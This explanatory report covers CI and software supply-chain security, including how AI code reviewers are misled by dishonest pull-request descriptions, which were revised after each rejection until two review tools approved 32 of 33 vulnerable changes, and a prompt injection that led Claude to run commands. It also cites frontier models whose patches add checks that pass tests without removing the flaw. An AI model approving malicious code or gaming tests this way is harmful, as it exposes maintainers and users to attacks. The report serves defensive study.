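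An automated reviewer can give a correct verdict but explain it wrongly. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) introduces a test for this, with 89 malicious pull requests and 50 benign ones. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) checked by hand the reasons six models gave for flagging vulnerable files. Opus 4.5 did best, but 46 per cent of its explanations were wrong. Staff who follow a wrong explanation may find nothing and dismiss a real attack.

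### How a misleading description sways the verdict

The person who submits a change also writes its description, and can use it to give the reviewing model false reasons to trust the code. Unlike a prompt injection, a dishonest description doesn't need to contain instructions for the model.

*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on about 1,000 pull requests that reintroduced known vulnerabilities, presenting the same code changes with different misleading descriptions. The strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, still rejected most of the pull requests. Some weaker models rejected fewer than 35 per cent when the description made claims they could not check, such as that somebody had already approved the change.

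These models may still have understood the code. GLM-5 accepted some changes because of a false claim of approval, but rejected the same changes more than 80 per cent of the time when they had other descriptions. The results exaggerate the weakness of Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, because Melo and colleagues kept only pull requests that had already fooled at least one of those two models.

An honest description can also sway a model. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept the code the same and changed what they told eight models about its author, the purpose of the review or an earlier verdict. GPT 5.2 caught about 21 percentage points more of the vulnerable C and C++ functions when the instructions stressed the harm of missing a flaw than when they stressed avoiding false alarms, but its false alarm rate also rose by about 22 points. The instructions made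 the model flag more code without making it better at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

BewAIre considers the author's history when it reviews a change. The hackerbot-claw account was seven days old and had no followers, and BewAIre reasonably counted this against it. In the wfx-loot campaign, however, the attacker used accounts stolen from trusted contributors, whose good reputation could have made the changes look safer than they were.

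Alexopoulos and colleagues also tested two widely used review systems, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, by trying to reintroduce 33 old vulnerabilities into private copies of real projects. Simple reassurances rarely helped and sometimes increased scrutiny. But when a model revised the description after each rejection, the reviewers eventually approved 32 of the 33 changes, at an average cost of under $2 per attempt. An attacker can do this in private, then submit only the version that worked to the real project.

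*Trusting the Tool* (2026), however, cites work by Thornton in which misleading comments in the code had no significant effect on leading models. That test used only 100 samples, so it could have missed a modest effect. Its comments may also have been less persuasive than a description revised after every failure. Companies have released newer models since most of these experiments, and some may be harder to mislead.

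The most reliable remedy in these studies is to hide the author's descriptions, commit messages and comments from the reviewer. When Alexopoulos and colleagues did this, the reviewers again caught every attack that had depended on that text. Telling a model to ignore such context did not work in tests by Shahriar and colleagues.

A project could have one model review the code alone and another check whether the description matches the code. This would probably cause more false alarms, because an honest explanation often shows why an odd-looking change is necessary. Hiding the description also won't help a reviewer find a flaw that it can't recognise in the code.

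## Finding and repairing weak workflows before they are attacked

BewAIre flagged the attack on Datadog within seconds, but by then the vulnerable workflow had already run the attacker's command. Defenders would do better to find and repair such workflows before they are attacked. Attackers can run the same search over the same public files, so finding a weakness first only helps if somebody repairs it before an attacker exploits it.

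### How common the weaknesses are

The theft from Trivy in February 2026 prompted Talbot, who works for the security company Plerion, to look for the same mistake elsewhere. Within two weeks, Talbot had scanned more than 5,400 security-related repositories, starting with the most popular.

| Repositories | Number |
|---|---|
| Scanned | Over 5,400 |
| Using pull_request_target | 488 |
| Flagged by the first search | 90 |
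| Confirmed as exploitable | 48 |
| Exploitable and without any guard | 34 |

Seven of the 48 exploitable projects were tools for finding security flaws. When Talbot tested rebuilt copies of the workflows from 11 of the 48, a stranger's code ran in 42 of 47 tests.

Fewer than 1 per cent of the scanned repositories were exploitable, or about 10 per cent of those that used the trigger. The second figure is close to prt-scan's success rate, which supports the idea that most of prt-scan's targets had nothing to exploit, although the samples differ.

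Academic surveys report much higher figures because they count less serious weaknesses. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which 99.8 per cent of 447,000 workflows had more privileges than they needed. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) cites a finding that more than 54 per cent of the reusable JavaScript actions in one sample had at least one security weakness. Excessive privileges make a break-in more damaging but don't give an outsider access, so Talbot's figure is a better guide to how many projects an attacker could enter through a pull request.

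### How a scanner traces outside text to a command

A static scanner reads a workflow file without running it. The more thorough ones use taint analysis, which marks every value that an outsider controls and follows it through the file to see whether it reaches a command. Consider these two steps:

```yaml
steps:
  - id: info
    env:
      BRANCH: ${{ github.head_ref }}
    run: echo "name=$BRANCH" >> "$GITHUB_OUTPUT"
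  - run: echo "Checking ${{ steps.info.outputs.name }}"
```

The first step reads the branch name from an environment variable, which is safe, and saves it as an output called `name`. The second step pastes that output into a command, which allows script injection. To find the flaw, a scanner has to:

1. recognise `github.head_ref` as text that an outsider can choose
2. follow it into `BRANCH` and then into the saved output
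3. notice that GitHub pastes the output into the second command before the shell starts
4. check whether a stranger can start the workflow, and with what privileges

CodeQL, GitHub's tool for analysing code, follows values in this way. According to Fares and colleagues, the free scanner zizmor flags any expression in double braces that GitHub pastes into a command, wherever the value came from. It would catch the flaw above, but it also flags values that an attacker can't do much with, such as the number of a pull request.

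### How far the scanners agree

Fares and colleagues compared nine free scanners on 2,722 workflows from the public repositories of nine large technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. They sorted the scanners' 83 rules into ten classes of weakness to compare the results. They left out CodeQL because part of it is not open source. The scanner versions dated from mid-2025 or earlier.

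The scanners disagreed widely. For injection weaknesses, zizmor reported 1,778, semgrep 255, poutine 107, actionlint 31 and scorecard 5. Even when totals were similar, the scanners could be counting different things. For privileged triggers, poutine reported 201 problems and zizmor 196, but zizmor flagged any such trigger, while poutine looked for one combined with something dangerous.

The researchers labelled 54 of the workflows by hand to find out which reports were right. They then measured each scanner's precision, the share of its findings that were real, and its recall, the share of real weaknesses it found.

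| Scanner | Weaknesses tested | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| zizmor | Seven classes | 23% | 59% |
| poutine | The same seven classes | 57% | 11% |
| semgrep | Injection | 73% | 57% |
| scharf | Components not fixed to an exact version | 99% | 90% |

The scanners were best at detecting the simplest weakness, a workflow that doesn't name an exact version of each component it uses. This weakness accounted for 330 of the 448 in the sample. Only 14 were injection weaknesses and three were dangerous uses of a privileged trigger, so the results for the flaws that attackers exploit most are based on very few cases.

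At 23 per cent precision, a maintainer has to read about four of zizmor's findings to find a real weakness. An attacker can try to exploit all four, because a false alarm results only in a failed pull request. Fares and colleagues recommend that every project start with poutine and actionlint, which raise fewer false alarms. Having fewer false alarms may keep maintainers from ignoring the results, but poutine missed 89 per cent of the weaknesses it was supposed to cover.

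Ma, Shi and colleagues report far better results for zizmor in *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026), with 96.8 per cent precision and 99.1 per cent recall on 200 workflow files. They used a newer version of the tool and included the easy findings about component versions. They also judged zizmor's findings directly, whereas Fares and colleagues compared them with a separate set of labels. Reviewers who start from a scanner's findings may be more inclined to accept them. Neither precision figure shows how many findings a stranger could exploit.

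Scanners built for ordinary workflows do badly on agentic ones. Wang and colleagues configured CodeQL to recognise the prompt inputs of each AI action, then ran it on their 13,392 workflows. It raised 1,486 alerts but found only 76 of the 496 weaknesses identified by their tool, TaintAWI. CodeQL did not track text past the model, so it missed every case in which a later script used the model's output. The comparison favours TaintAWI because all 496 weaknesses came from its reports.

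TaintAWI searched the whole collection in about 12 minutes, using little more than one processor core on average. An attacker with a similar tool could produce the same list just as quickly.

### Language models as auditors

Scanners raise many false alarms because they miss a project's safeguards. A workflow may check that only a maintainer can start it, for example, but programmers write such checks in too many ways for a fixed rule to cover. GitHub says its Security Lab uses a language model to sort CodeQL's alerts about workflows. The lab divides the work into small tasks because a model often skips steps when given one long list of instructions.

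The model first records the workflow's triggers, permissions and secrets, and checks whether the project has switched the workflow off. It then examines the text that reaches the command and looks for other workflows that call the vulnerable one. It has to support its notes with exact file names and line numbers. If these checks don't rule out the alert, the model writes a report, and a person decides whether the flaw is real.

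The lab found about 30 real vulnerabilities this way over a few months, including some in JavaScript code. It mostly used Claude Sonnet 3.5, which is now several generations old. GitHub doesn't say how many alerts the model sorted or how many real flaws it wrongly dismissed. The method can't find a flaw that CodeQL never flagged.

Defenders can read some information that attackers normally can't, such as the reasons people recorded for dismissing earlier alerts in the same repository. The lab gives these reasons to the model. In one case, they described a custom permission check that made the flagged issue harmless.

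Models do much worse when they judge a whole workflow without a scanner's help. In *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?*, Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2026) turned GitHub's documentation into a checklist of 30 items and had four small open-weight models apply it to 95 workflows from Java projects. Each model made 2,850 assessments, answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable".

The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

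κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The models' agreement had a kappa of 0.28, where 0 means that they agreed no more than they would by chance and 1 means that they always agreed. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that the models agreed 64 per cent of the time. All four gave the same answer in only 27 per cent of the checks.

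Agreement also doesn't make an answer correct. On 295 answers that people had checked, the most accurate of the four models, Phi-4, was right 49 per cent of the time, and GPT-5, which the researchers used to settle disputes, was right 48 per cent. Random guessing among three answers would score about 33 per cent. Abrokwah and Ghaleb also report that GPT-5 agreed with experts in 87 per cent of a sample of disputed cases, which is hard to reconcile with the 48 per cent figure. All five models are old or small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of what the best models could do now.

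The study's overall compliance figure of 28 per cent makes the workflows look worse than they probably are. It counts only the checks that at least three models agreed were met, and it rose to 38 per cent after GPT-5 and human reviewers settled some of the disputes. Both figures are percentages of all 2,850 checks, although 43 per cent of the answers were "not applicable". Leaving those out could raise the final figure to around two thirds. Many of the items checked, such as whether jobs have clear names, also have little to do with security.

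The permissions result is more worrying, since only four of the 95 workflows passed that check. But agreement between the models was lower for permissions than for any other part of the workflow, so a person would need to confirm this result too.

### Repairing workflows automatically

Most repairs to a workflow are only a few lines long, but a project may need to make the same repair in many places, because many projects keep separate branches for older versions that people still use. Ma and colleagues checked 474,490 release branches for weaknesses that maintainers had fixed on the default branch, and found that 47 per cent of the release branches still had them. When maintainers deliberately carried a repair over, they took a median of 243 days.

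Strangers can exploit only some of these old copies, because pull_request_target uses only the workflow file on the default branch. The old copies are still dangerous when a project uses them to build releases, because they may run an action whose version tag an attacker has moved, as happened with Trivy's action.

Ma and colleagues built WorkflowBP to copy the repairs to other branches. It turns a maintainer's repair into a short list of edits, then finds the right job and step on each branch by matching what they do, since their names and order often differ. When it can't place an edit, it uses a language model to revise the list. An ordinary program makes the changes and looks up the exact commit identifier for each action, because language models tend to output fake ones.

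The researchers tested several methods on 12,000 unrepaired files:

| Method | Repairs that passed the checks |
|---|---|
| WorkflowBP with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.9% |
| The same model rewriting the whole file | 49.5% |
| WorkflowBP without a model | 27.4% |
| zizmor's automatic repair | 22.2% |
| Copying the original change | 18.0% |
| Updating one component, as GitHub's Dependabot does | 13.0% |

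A repair passed if it removed the weakness without creating another, kept the file valid, left the permissions of other jobs alone and changed nothing unrelated. The zizmor tool broke the last rule in 56 per cent of the files. Some of the changes that broke this rule may have been useful repairs of other weaknesses. The researchers ran only 17 of WorkflowBP's repaired workflows, and all finished successfully.

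Each accepted repair cost less than one US cent in model fees, so cost is hardly an obstacle. Getting maintainers to use the repairs was much harder. The researchers sent 176 reports to active projects, each with a repair attached:

| Response | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed the problem | 44 |
| Declined | 62 |
| No reply | 70 |

When the researchers wrote, maintainers had resolved 16 of the 44 confirmed problems, two by merging the repair and 14 by deleting the old branch, which is often the better solution. The most common reason for declining a repair was that nobody planned to maintain the branch any more. These responses are reasonable for old branches, and maintainers might accept more repairs for exploitable flaws on the default branch.

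Flaws in ordinary software are harder to repair than flaws in workflow files. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex vulnerabilities. The models rarely produced a complete repair that left the rest of the program's behaviour unchanged. They often closed only some of the routes to the flaw, or added a check that let the program pass the tests without removing the cause. Six difficult cases can't establish a general success rate, but the results are a good reason to have a skilled person review such repairs.

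### From a report to a fix

Many projects give researchers no private way to report a flaw. Of the 496 confirmed weaknesses that TaintAWI found, 343 were previously unknown. Wang and colleagues focused on 187 of these, in repositories that had at least one star (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) or a workflow that had run successfully. For 102 of the 187, they found no private reporting channel. To avoid publishing the details, they first asked the maintainers to set one up.

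The researchers formally reported the other 85. At the time of writing, maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 flaws, which is 13 per cent of the 187. If all 24 were among the 85 formally reported, the rate for that group would be 28 per cent. The 13 per cent figure is a better measure of how many projects became safer, while the 28 per cent figure is a better measure of how maintainers respond when they receive the details. The researchers list 21 of the flaws as fixed, many of them in tiny projects.

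Keeping a weakness secret offers little protection when the workflow file is public. Another 153 of the 496 weaknesses were already publicly known but unfixed. Defenders can find weak workflows about as fast as attackers can, but they fall behind because they have to wait for someone to reply and act, while attackers don't.

The same delay affects a much larger collection of AI-found flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its models to find vulnerabilities in important software of all kinds. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes the security company VulnCheck's analysis of Anthropic's public ledger. On 2 November the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, while another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent.

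Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for the same day shows a better result, with 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws, or 12 per cent. The ledger may be out of date, since VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that Anthropic updates it only in occasional batches.

VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 of the project's findings. This is unfair because the total includes every crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared the criticism with Anthropic's own figures and found it only partly justified. The ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products.

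The backlog of unpatched flaws is still growing. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6 per cent, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November the patched share had doubled to 12 per cent, but the number of unpatched flaws had roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

### The cost of checking reports

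Somebody has to check each report before anyone can act on it. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months but that people had reviewed only about 6,000. It now lets maintainers request a free scan and check the results themselves. According to Poireault, Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them.

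This gets warnings to maintainers sooner, but maintainers then have to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 of them by early November. Nineteen described no vulnerability, six described minor ones, and VulnCheck lists the other nine as awaiting assessment. If each of the 34 took two hours to examine, he would have spent 68 hours to confirm six minor flaws.

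curl may be an unusually hard case, because security researchers have examined it for years and few easy flaws are likely to remain. Anthropic claims that 94.2 per cent of the findings reviewed so far were real. That figure could be accurate for reports that experts have already checked and still be a poor guide to the unchecked ones.

Automated repairs can use up maintainers' time in the same way. Ma and colleagues found one project where a repair was missing from 2,971 branches, and opening a separate pull request for each would overwhelm the people trying to help. An unsolicited change to CI files also looks much like one of prt-scan's malicious pull requests, so careful maintainers have good reason to distrust it. Maintainers turned down 62 of the reports from Ma and colleagues, in six cases because the maintainers didn't accept reports from automated tools.

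## Changing the platform's defaults

Ma and colleagues offered 176 repairs to active projects, and maintainers confirmed the problem in only 44 cases. GitHub can change how a trigger or the cache works without waiting for maintainers to reply, and the change can reach every repository at once, including abandoned ones.

For years GitHub changed its defaults cautiously. Houwing (2026) recounts in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* that the company added a setting in 2022 to stop workflows from approving pull requests, but left approval on by default to avoid breaking existing projects. In 2023 it made the workflow token read-only by default, but only in new organisations and repositories. GitHub Actions now runs about 71 million jobs a day, so a change that broke one job in a thousand would break about 71,000 a day.

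GitHub changed much more between March and July 2026, in both Actions and npm, which it owns. It summarised the changes on 28 July in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*.

| Change in 2026 | Step of an attack it breaks | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout action refuses a fork's code (June) | Running a stranger's code | Yes, except where a workflow names an exact version |
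| Rules on who and what may start a workflow (June) | Running a stranger's code | No |
| Read-only cache for runs that strangers can start (June) | Reaching a privileged job | Yes |
| npm publishing from CircleCI without a permanent password (April) | Stealing credentials | No |
| Network firewall (technical preview) | Sending stolen data out | No |
| Staged publishing on npm (May) | Publishing a malicious release | No |
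| Install scripts off in npm 12 (announced in June) | Running malware during installation | Yes, from version 12 |
| Three-day delay on dependency updates (July) | Spreading before anyone notices | Yes |

Neither GitHub's summary nor InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* gives adoption figures, though the InfoQ article describes the strongest protections as optional and "unevenly adopted". LeMagIT's *GitHub décline son arsenal pour limiter les attaques de type « Pwn Request »* (2026) argues that the strategy will work only if the whole ecosystem agrees to use the tools. That is true of the optional changes, but the defaults protect even users who don't know about them.

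### Running a stranger's code

Version 7 of the checkout action, which GitHub released on 18 June, checks what triggered the run before it fetches any code. The step fails if the trigger was `pull_request_target`, or a `workflow_run` event that followed a pull request, and the workflow would fetch code from the fork. A maintainer who needs the old behaviour can restore it with the `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` setting, whose name is easy for a reviewer or scanner to spot.

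GitHub then added the same check to older versions. It had planned to do this on 16 July but postponed it, and the newsletter Main Branch gives 20 July as the actual date. Workflows that specify a general version, such as `actions/checkout@v4`, received the check automatically. Workflows that specify an exact commit did not, so projects that had followed the usual security advice have to upgrade by hand. Many projects had ignored that advice, which probably helped the check reach more of them.

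The check does not stop a workflow from fetching a fork's code with an ordinary `git` command, or from downloading a file that an unprivileged run produced. It also does not cover the `issue_comment` trigger, so it would not have protected Akri, where a comment started the attacker's version script.

GitHub (2026) also introduced rules that it checks before a workflow run begins. Actor rules list the people, roles and apps that may start workflows, and event rules list the permitted triggers. Without such rules, anyone who can write to a repository can start its workflows. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI*, reports that the rules left preview on 17 September and can now cover a single workflow file. A project can therefore let every contributor run the tests but allow only a few people to start the release workflow.

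The rules were optional at first, but GitHub then used them to block the pull_request_target trigger by default. It had previously advised maintainers not to use the trigger. The block applies to any public repository that has no event policy of its own, unless the owner allows the trigger.

Going by Talbot's survey, the block also interrupts about nine safe projects for every exploitable one. This probably explains why GitHub introduced it slowly. GitHub moved the start from 2 November to 2 December and scheduled two trial blocks of two hours each in November so that maintainers would see which workflows failed.

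If a labelling workflow stops working, its maintainer can allow the trigger for that workflow file alone or for the whole repository. Allowing it for the whole repository is quicker but removes most of the protection.

GitHub had already closed a smaller loophole in December 2025. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) explains that the `pull_request_target` trigger now always uses the workflow file on the default branch. Before that, an attacker could open a pull request against an old branch whose workflow still had a flaw that the maintainers had fixed elsewhere.

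### Reaching a privileged job through the cache

As described earlier, a pull_request_target run could, until June, save files to the shared cache that a release workflow later restored. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a run now gets a read-only token for the shared cache if someone other than a collaborator can trigger the event and the run would use the default branch's cache. Runs started by a push or a schedule can still save to the shared cache, and ordinary pull_request runs can still save to their separate cache.

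If a restricted job tries to save to the cache, it logs a warning and continues. Most projects will notice a slower build at most, and they can fill the cache from a trusted workflow instead. A workflow can opt out through the `cache-mode` setting, but an outsider can't use it to bypass the restriction, because these triggers run the project's own workflow file.

This is probably the best of the changes. It barely inconveniences maintainers and applies without any action from them. It also protects against both a stranger's build script and a language model that has been tricked, because it works the same way regardless of who or what runs the command that tries to save.

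Other companies that run CI have had to separate caches too. Depot's *GitHub Actions cache is now scoped by repository* (2025) reports that the company's cache had let any repository in an organisation read what another had saved, so a public repository and a private one could share files. Depot limited each entry to the repository that saved it.

### Stealing credentials

Trusted publishing lets a workflow publish to npm without storing a long-lived token that an attacker could steal. The workflow instead proves its identity with a signed statement, much as it would to a cloud provider. npm already accepted these statements from GitHub Actions and GitLab, and it added CircleCI in April. GitHub calls removing long-lived credentials the most effective step a project can take.

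The arrangement protects against someone who steals a token and uses it elsewhere, but much less against someone who can run code inside the publishing job. The April change also covers only npm, so it would not have applied to the LiteLLM attack. LiteLLM kept its permanent publishing passwords on CircleCI, but the attackers used them on PyPI.

The network firewall is meant to stop stolen data from leaving the runner, but for now it only records connections. In its March roadmap, GitHub (2026) plans to run the firewall outside the virtual machine, so that malicious code with complete control of the runner can't switch it off. Organisations will also be able to block every destination they have not approved.

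Such a firewall would have helped against wfx-loot. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* describes how the attacker first sent stolen data to a few IP addresses, then switched to the messaging service Telegram on the third day. A list of blocked addresses stopped working then, but a list of permitted addresses would have blocked Telegram too. Neither list would have stopped prt-scan, which sent its data out through GitHub.

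GitHub has also made it easier to cancel stolen credentials. Since March, its revocation service has accepted app tokens as well as personal access tokens, wherever somebody finds them. The wfx-loot attacker used both kinds. StepSecurity traced 173 of the test pull requests to tokens that GitHub had issued to the hosting company Fly.io's app, although it found no evidence of a break-in at Fly.io. Cancelling only personal access tokens would have left the accounts behind those pull requests open.

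### Spreading to other projects

Staged publishing holds a new version of an npm package until a maintainer approves it with a second login step. An attacker with only a stolen publishing token can then submit a malicious release but can't make it public. GitHub promised the feature in *Strengthening supply chain security* in December 2025 and released it in May.

The effect of staged publishing on a worm depends on how many projects choose it. If each compromised project leads to R more on average, and a share s of the packages that the worm reaches use staged publishing, the average falls to R × (1 − s). The worm dies out once this average is below 1, which requires s > 1 − 1/R. More than half of the packages would have to use staged publishing if R is 2, and more than three quarters if R is 4. An optional setting may never reach that level, although adoption by the most popular packages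 would reduce the average faster than the formula suggests.

Some projects can't require manual approval for everything. A maintainer who had to approve every automatic preview of a proposed change would probably stop making previews.

npm 12 deals with the next stage, when somebody installs a malicious package. It doesn't run a package's installation scripts unless the user has approved them. It also refuses, by default, packages that come from a web address or a Git repository instead of the index. InfoQ warns that this will break builds whose owners never checked what ran during installation.

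Malware can still run when a program first loads the package. On a programmer's computer, the delay between installing and loading the package may give someone time to discover the attack. In CI the delay is short, because tests usually load a package minutes after installing it.

Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits until a release is three days old before opening a pull request, but still proposes security fixes at once. The delay would have kept Dependabot from recommending the malicious LiteLLM versions, which PyPI withdrew after about 40 minutes. It does not protect a project that installs the newest version of a tool on every run, as LiteLLM did with Trivy.

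### The hold on suspicious runs and later changes

None of the changes in GitHub's summary does much to stop an attacker who logs in with a valid token and adds a malicious workflow. GitHub (2026) announced a separate protection against this on the same day. When GitHub identifies a run as potentially malicious, it holds the run until someone with write access approves it while logged in to the website, which an attacker with only a token can't do. The protection applies to all public repositories and needs no configuration.

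The best evidence that requiring approval works comes from a campaign called Gheist. In *Gheist*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) traced more than 13,500 branches that attackers had created from over 850 stolen accounts since 15 September. Each branch added a workflow meant to print the project's secrets in its log, which the attackers planned to download before deleting the run. McCarthy and Ramati checked an unstated number of public runs, and all of them were still waiting for approval, even though the attackers kept changing their code.

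Private repositories had no such protection. In those repositories, the same workflow finished and the attackers deleted the run, according to audit logs. A few hours later, somebody used cloud credentials to list the contents of one organisation's password store. Private repositories often hold more valuable secrets than public ones, so GitHub has excluded some of the repositories where a hold would help most.

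TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) points out that GitHub hasn't disclosed what makes a run suspicious or how often it expects the check to be wrong. Secrecy makes the check harder to evade, but an attacker can still test different versions of an attack in their own public repository and see which ones GitHub holds.

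On 28 October GitHub released lockfiles for workflows, about a month later than its roadmap had planned. A lockfile records the exact commit of every action a workflow uses, including actions that other actions call, whereas naming a commit in the workflow file fixes only the action called directly. If the code no longer matches the record, the run stops before any job starts. Since August 2025, GitHub (2025) has also let administrators require exact commits or block a compromised action by name. These features all help against an attacker who moves version tags, but somebody has to set them up.

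The roadmap also included secrets that only a particular workflow or branch can use, so a workflow that an intruder added would not receive them. This restriction would protect against stolen tokens better than any of the optional changes in the July summary, but the summary did not list it as finished.

### Six campaigns tested against the changes

The table assumes that each change was already in force when the attack happened. Most of the changes were in fact in force for wfx-loot and the 2026 wave of GhostAction, because both attacks came after July.

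| Attack | Would a default have stopped it? | What the owner could have added |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Yes, the checkout action would have refused the fork's code | Nothing more needed |
| Trivy, February | Yes, through the block on pull_request_target, unless the owner had allowed the trigger | An event rule against the trigger |
| Trivy, March | No, the attacker had valid credentials | Little, though lockfiles would have protected workflows that used its action |
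| prt-scan | Mostly, through the checkout action and the block | An event rule against the trigger |
| Cline | Partly, because the read-only cache would have cut the route to the publishing tokens | Staged publishing, to hold the npm release |
| GhostAction, 2026 | Partly, through the hold and GitHub's later action | Secrets that a named reviewer has to unlock |
| wfx-loot | No, the script ran despite the hold | A firewall that blocks unknown destinations |

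The result for awesome-go is the most certain. Its workflow used `actions/checkout@v6` to fetch the latest commit from the pull request, one of the exact combinations that the action now blocks. The result for Trivy is less certain, because a workflow that pinned the checkout action to an exact commit would not have received the new check.

At Cline, the changes would have limited the damage without preventing the prompt injection. Anyone could still have told Claude to run commands and stolen the key for Anthropic's service. npm 12 would have blocked the install script in adnanthekhan's tests, but Claude had a shell, so an attacker could have asked it to run the script directly. Staged publishing would not have covered the tokens for the two editor marketplaces, which are separate from npm.

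GhostAction resumed about a month after GitHub introduced the hold, and the attackers still planted their workflow in tens of thousands of repositories. Some of those workflows may never have run, so counting them could overstate the extent of the theft.

The wfx-loot campaign shows the limits of the hold most clearly. StepSecurity found that the attacker sometimes pasted malicious code into a shell script that the project's CI already ran, such as an update script. This leaves the workflow file unchanged, which may be how some runs avoided the hold. Actor rules would not have helped much either, because the stolen accounts belonged to people the project would normally allow to start workflows.

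GitHub's defaults therefore work well against attackers who have no access to a repository, but less consistently against those with stolen credentials. The defaults would have prevented most of the break-ins by hackerbot-claw and prt-scan that used pull_request_target, but the largest campaigns of 2026 used valid credentials.

The changes also don't prevent script injection, in which GitHub pastes a stranger's text into a command. The attack on elementary-data used this method and needed no fork, checkout or cache. GitHub could reject expressions that insert such text, or automatically pass their values as environment variables, but many working projects rely on the present behaviour.

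### Delays or signatures

Programmers disagree about whether waiting is a sensible defence. Much of the argument that InfoQ collected from the discussion site Hacker News was about another change from June. When someone changes the email address of an important npm account or logs in to it with a recovery code, npm now blocks the account from publishing for 72 hours, so that the real owner has time to notice a takeover.

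Some commenters thought 72 hours was far too short, since maintainers go on holiday and attackers often attack on Fridays. One suggested measuring how long maintainers take to respond to a compromise, then setting the delay slightly longer than most of them take.

Another commenter, lrvick, argued that a delay of this length would not help in the worst cases. He had paid eight dollars for the expired email domain of an npm package's only author. Whoever owns the domain can receive the author's password-reset messages, and an attacker could have used the package to send code to about 70,000 companies. If the author has abandoned the address, nobody is likely to object within three days.

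lrvick wants authors to sign their packages, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. The author keeps a private key and uses it to produce a signature for each release. Anyone who installs the package can check the signature with the matching public key. A thief who takes over the npm account doesn't have the private key, so the malicious release fails the check. According to lrvick, npm has rejected proposals for this for a decade, even as an option. InfoQ gives the reason as a fear of putting contributors off.

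The commenter acdha replied that Linux distributions are safer mainly because few people can publish updates and because updates arrive after a delay. If attackers control the system that builds the software, it will sign their version too. LiteLLM's October compromise supports this, since the company's own release system built and signed the malicious version. But the argument applies best to keys that the build system can use. The intruder at LiteLLM could not have used a key that the author kept elsewhere, provided the author looked at the release before signing it.

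Staged publishing offers some of the same protection as signing, because a person has to approve the release outside CI. But users have to trust npm to decide whether the approval is genuine, and an attacker who has taken over the author's email may be able to recover the account and approve the release. With signing, the user's own computer checks the signature. However, signatures protect only people whose software refuses unsigned packages, and no maintainer can make that happen alone.

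One commenter criticised Dependabot's three-day wait as remarkably low-tech for a company that can analyse code on a huge scale. Another replied that a delay still works when attackers disguise their code in a new way, and gives scanners time to catch up.

The known attacks are evidence for the delay. Defenders dealt with the poisoned Nx Console extension, the altered Cline release and the compromised Trivy action within about 12 hours, so the tools that installed them would have avoided all three by waiting a day.

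These times would be longer if nobody installed new releases early. Callum McMahon discovered the LiteLLM malware because it froze his computer, which could not have happened if everyone had waited. The delay therefore depends on people and programs that examine releases without relying on them, such as Datadog's scanner for npm and PyPI. Malware that such scanners miss can stay inactive for three days. A signature check would still reject it on the fourth day if the attacker had stolen only a publishing token, so the two defences are better used together.

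## The advantages each side holds

GitHub can change a default for every repository at once, and attackers have nothing comparable. Attackers benefit, for example, from free accounts, public workflow files and targets that often take months to repair a known flaw. How much each advantage helps depends on what the attacker wants and what access they already have.

### What favours attackers

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, repeats the common argument that an attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to build a perfectly secure system. In CI, this holds for an attacker who will accept any victim, because some of the thousands of projects will have an exploitable mistake in a workflow. The argument is less convincing when the attacker wants a particular project, because its workflows may not contain such a mistake.

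One weakness is also rarely enough to do serious harm. The attacker has to get code running, find a useful credential, change something that other people install, and finish before anyone reacts. A defender can stop the attack at any of these points, as Datadog did with its branch rules. But a careful project can still be harmed by someone else's weakness, as LiteLLM was when it ran the compromised Trivy.

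Workflow files are public, so attackers can look for weak ones without alerting anybody. Searching with a model is cheap if ordinary software first picks out the parts worth reading. *MalTotal* (2026) used this method to look for malicious code in 2,168 repositories, and the model processed 19.2 million tokens (the word fragments providers charge for), 94 per cent fewer than if it had read every file. Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model* gives GPT-5.5's price as $5 per million input tokens. At that price, the search would cost about $96, or 4 cents per repository.

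Defenders can run the same search for the same price, and owners need to search only their own projects. Because the files are public, strangers can also warn a project's owners, as Talbot and other researchers have done. Hiding the files would remove that help and would not stop an attacker who has stolen a contributor's token.

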